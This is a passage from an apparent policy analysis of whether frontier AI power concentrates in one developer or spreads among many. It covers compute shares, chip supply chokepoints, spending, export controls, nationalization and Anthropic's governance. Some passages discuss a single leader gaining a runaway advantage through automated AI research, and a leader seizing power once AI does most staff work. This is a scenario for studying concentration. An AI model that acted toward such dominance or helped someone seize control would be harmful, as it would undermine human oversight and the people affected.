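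A lag that grew as AI did more of the research would also favour a single winner. The lag should be measured in doublings rather than months. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, followers who were three months behind have to cut their lag to a month and a half to hold the leader's advantage at 1.7 times. If their lag stays at three months, the advantage grows to 2.8 times.

If followers fell no further behind, measured in doublings, while AI took over most research work, that would be strong evidence of diffusion, because automated research is the main mechanism expected to produce a runaway leader. So far we have seen only a weak version of this test. The gap between public models in cybersecurity did not widen noticeably while Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26%. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds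 that an open model released in November matched a closed model from June, and that the gap has "broadly held" since July. But people still led about three-quarters of the research at Anthropic in August, and models trained with help from the automated work may not be public yet.

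## Who controls the chips, the money and the access

A developer three months behind the leader can catch up only if it gets the chips, the money and sometimes the government licences to train its next model. Whoever supplies these has some power over the race, no matter whose model is best. Shares of computing power, spending, export rules and voting rights are therefore worth tracking alongside test scores.

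### Which developers use the computing power

AI chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column assumes that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was running worldwide:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
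|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 4% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these five developers is about 2,220, above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Most of that figure comes from counting only five developers, since five equal ones would score 2,000. When their shares are calculated from the world total, they contribute only about 325 points.

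The world total is uncertain because newly sold chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million chips were running at the end of 2025. The five developers would have had 51% of the total if it was 12 million and 38% if it was 16 million. The other chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

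The estimates for individual developers are also rough. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, but Google and Meta don't reveal how much of their computing power goes to their AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

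The leaders' share could grow quickly. In an example from Epoch, two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% in five years. OpenAI grew at about this rate in 2024 and 2025, but the two companies in the example could not keep it up once they were using most of the world's chips.

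### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold. It puts Microsoft at about 3.5 million, Amazon at 2.5 million, Meta at 2.3 million and Oracle at 1 million. Together, these five companies owned an estimated 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

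They contribute about 1,240 points to an index of chip ownership. If all the remaining owners were as big as Oracle, they would add about 145 more, for a total of about 1,385, still below 1,800.

Google owns far more chips than anyone else, but it rents many of them out, including to Anthropic, so its own laboratory may have less computing power than OpenAI. Anthropic depends on companies that compete with it. In 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and raises its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 because of the deal. Renting from another supplier makes Anthropic less dependent on each of the others, though it still owns few chips.

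### Which countries have the chips

The United States has a much larger share of AI computing power than any company. Epoch AI used customs records to track where AI chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful models.

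The United States and China together contribute 5,284 points to an index of countries, more than four times the figure for the five largest owners. As with cloud computing, the country figure matters only if the US government can direct American companies.

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power depend on what researchers count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would raise China's share to about 8%, or 13% at the top of the range. Epoch's May 2025 figure of 15% covered only large computer clusters.

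SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also describes large-scale smuggling, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. For comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### One supplier with many customers

An advanced AI chip passes through several countries. A company such as Nvidia designs it, usually in the United States. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon by lithography, which projects their pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can use it. Other factories make the memory and join it to the processor, a step called packaging. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?*, a strategic analysis from February 2026, gives the following shares:

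| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Manufacture of leading-edge chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% |
| Light-sensitive coatings and silicon wafers | Japanese companies | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 88% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan) | About 75% |

*Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) is less thorough than Epoch's work, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

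ASML could keep every chip maker from expanding at the leading edge, but it can't make an AI chip itself. TSMC can make one, but needs ASML's machines, Japanese materials and other companies' designs. Each of these companies can block production but can't produce chips alone. But a singleton must be able to act without anyone else being able to stop it. Suppliers also earn more by selling to all the competing developers than to just one, which tends to keep several developers competing.

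A developer barred by a veto from buying more chips would keep the ones it had, but its share of the world's computing power would still shrink quickly. The world total roughly tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, a developer with 10% of the total would have 3.3% after one year and 1.1% after two.

More chip designers would not remove the veto. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. This makes Google and its customers less dependent on Nvidia, but factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. China's Huawei offers a more independent alternative, but Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

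The United States and China depend on each other for chip production. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chip makers come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chip production needs. Epoch calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, so a complete break between them would harm both countries, but China more.

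### The cost of staying in the race

Epoch expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so they make sense only if Anthropic expects to keep growing fast.

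Spending commitments are a poor guide to a company's power because they also tie it to its suppliers. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, while Amazon held notes and shares in Anthropic worth about $74 billion on paper, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix have also invested in Anthropic, according to its announcement of a 2026 funding round. If a supplier invests $5 billion in a developer, which then spends it on the supplier's products, the same $5 billion appears once as investment and again as sales.

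New developers can enter the race, but on a smaller scale. Safe Superintelligence, which has no comparable business to fund it, raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion more in April 2025. The forecasting company FutureSearch's median estimate is that Safe Superintelligence will have 0.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, a little over a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. According to Epoch, the six leading Chinese developers, though established, together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

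The leaders may run into a limit as well. Once they use most of the world's chips, they can quadruple their computing power every year only if the industry's total also quadruples. Epoch calculates that this would require spending to more than double annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's American economy. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, the leaders will have to slow down, which could give followers time to catch up.

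### Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop, however many people use it, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little, so the largest seller can spread its development costs over the most customers. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models therefore tend toward natural monopoly.

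Whether several developers can survive depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of a model. A simple upper limit is

number of developers = revenue left after serving customers ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier

The same high development cost can leave room for only one company in a small market but several in a large one. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Up to six equal developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while that $60 billion margin only doubles, the limit falls to four (120 ÷ 30). If the margin triples while the cost only doubles, the limit rises to nine (180 ÷ 20). The actual number would be lower, since competition reduces prices.

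In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers, but warned that economies of scale could still tip the market toward one of them. They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. For example, a cloud company with its own AI model could charge competing developers more for chips or give its own model priority.

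Customers have changed suppliers quickly so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion by the end of March, according to Epoch. Some of this growth came from new spending on AI rather than from competitors, but it shows that OpenAI's early lead did not give it control of the market. The large cloud companies also sell access to several developers' models, so a business can often try another model without moving its data to another cloud.

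PitchBook argues that big customers are harder to win away. It expects contracts worth over $1 million a year to last because these customers have built Anthropic's products into their work and rely on its support, which a free model doesn't provide. A good test would be whether they stay after another company's model has been better or cheaper for a year. Sales growth can't settle this, because it can be steep even while customers remain free to leave.

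Computing power has become more expensive for small developers. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch attributes largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the leading companies pay these prices too. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. This loss doesn't rule out a future monopoly, since a company may accept losses while it tries to outlast its competitors.

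### How long Anthropic withheld a model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. About two months later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

The public did not get everything the selected organizations had, because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A better measure of exclusivity is how long everyone else took to match the withheld ability. An open-weight Chinese model could build complete attacks five months after Mythos Preview, so Anthropic controlled who had this skill for at most five months.

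Whether five months is long enough depends on the goal. An organization that needs three months to repair its software gains an advantage over attackers, but a company trying to dominate the world would have to turn the same five months into a lasting military lead.

Release dates don't show whether a company used a model internally first, or why it released the model. The reason might be that the model has become safer, that a competitor is about to release one, or that the company needs the revenue.

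### Export controls

#### The American rule on renting chips

Chinese companies could get around American limits on chip exports by renting the chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses.

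Linked data centres count as one, so a cloud company can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. This could help American cloud companies gain market share in those countries even as it keeps chips from China.

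The responsible agency's announcement (BIS 2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Their involvement makes the chip supply look like a tool of national strategy as well as trade policy. The rule tightens access to chips, but it also formally removes an earlier, unenforced control on exporting the trained parameters of some AI models.

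Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how far American policy could change the balance. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies:

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make chips | 2030, if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China may rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
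| Strict controls and enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result falls between these policies. By 2030, Chinese production could matter as much as American controls, since the ratio is 5 both under relaxed controls with weak Chinese production and under strict controls with strong Chinese production.

The lead in AI models is smaller than these ratios suggest, because matching an older model takes less computing power every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 11 months, and a country with a seventeenth could do so in about 19 months. A wider gap in chips would therefore delay China's progress to a given level of AI, but would not by itself prevent it.

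#### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models that Chinese companies install overseas, but not models that foreigners use through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

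These exceptions matter because China produces the best open-weight models. If the government removed the exceptions, developers elsewhere would lose an important source of new models, although they could keep those they had already downloaded. Counting the controls a government has announced would not show whether it still lets anyone download the models.

### Mergers and nationalization

A government could concentrate AI much faster than the market by merging developers or taking them over. The best-known formal proposal in the United States came from a congressional commission, which in 2024 recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project. The five developers in Epoch's September 2026 estimates were still separate. SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed the owner of one leading developer but did not reduce the number of leading developers.

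Patell and Guest note that the US government awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That amount would be about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing such a contract would hardly threaten its business. In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, which made it a large shareholder but did not give it control of the company.

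Computing power can also move between developers without a merger. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government forces OpenBrain's competitors to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. SpaceX voluntarily rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power, but SpaceX could still compete later because the rental was for a limited time.

Officials could direct a company's most important work through classified contracts, which would be harder to notice than a formal takeover. A minority stake may attract a lot of attention but give a government little control.

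### Who can overrule a developer's leaders

Even if one developer came to dominate, it would matter whether a single person could direct it. Anthropic's share structure divides this power between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the co-founders hold it through a company of their own.

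The founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes, so it would win even if every other shareholder voted against it. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control, and big investors may have little either. For example, the $32 billion of preferred stock in Amazon's stake carried no votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their majority. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

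Control here is concentrated, but no one person holds it as long as the founders can disagree and the trust stays independent. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it, so the rules for amending it matter as much as the trust's current powers.

Legal authority also doesn't guarantee that people will obey. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Employees at other companies could use the same threat against a leader who tried to seize power, unless AI systems already did most of their work.

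### Readings to watch

The table gives the readings that would point toward concentration or diffusion:

| Signal | Concentration | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Use of computing power | One or two developers use more than half of the world total | The five largest together stay below half |
| Chip ownership | The owners stop renting to competing developers | Competing developers can rent from more companies |
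| Shares by country | The American share of new computing power keeps rising from 78% | Other countries' shares grow for several years |
| Chip supply | A key supplier, or its government, serves only one developer | A second company sells extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Capital | Costs outgrow revenue and developers drop out | New companies can pay for competitive models |
| Switching | Customers stay with a seller whose model is worse and more expensive | Customers leave within months |
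| Restricted release | Nobody matches a withheld model for years | Several developers match it within months |
| Export controls | Licences cut off most rivals, who cannot make their own chips | Rivals build or buy substitutes |
| State action | A government merges developers or directs their research | Governments buy from several independent developers |
| Corporate control | One person can replace the board and change the rules | Independent bodies can block or dismiss a leader |
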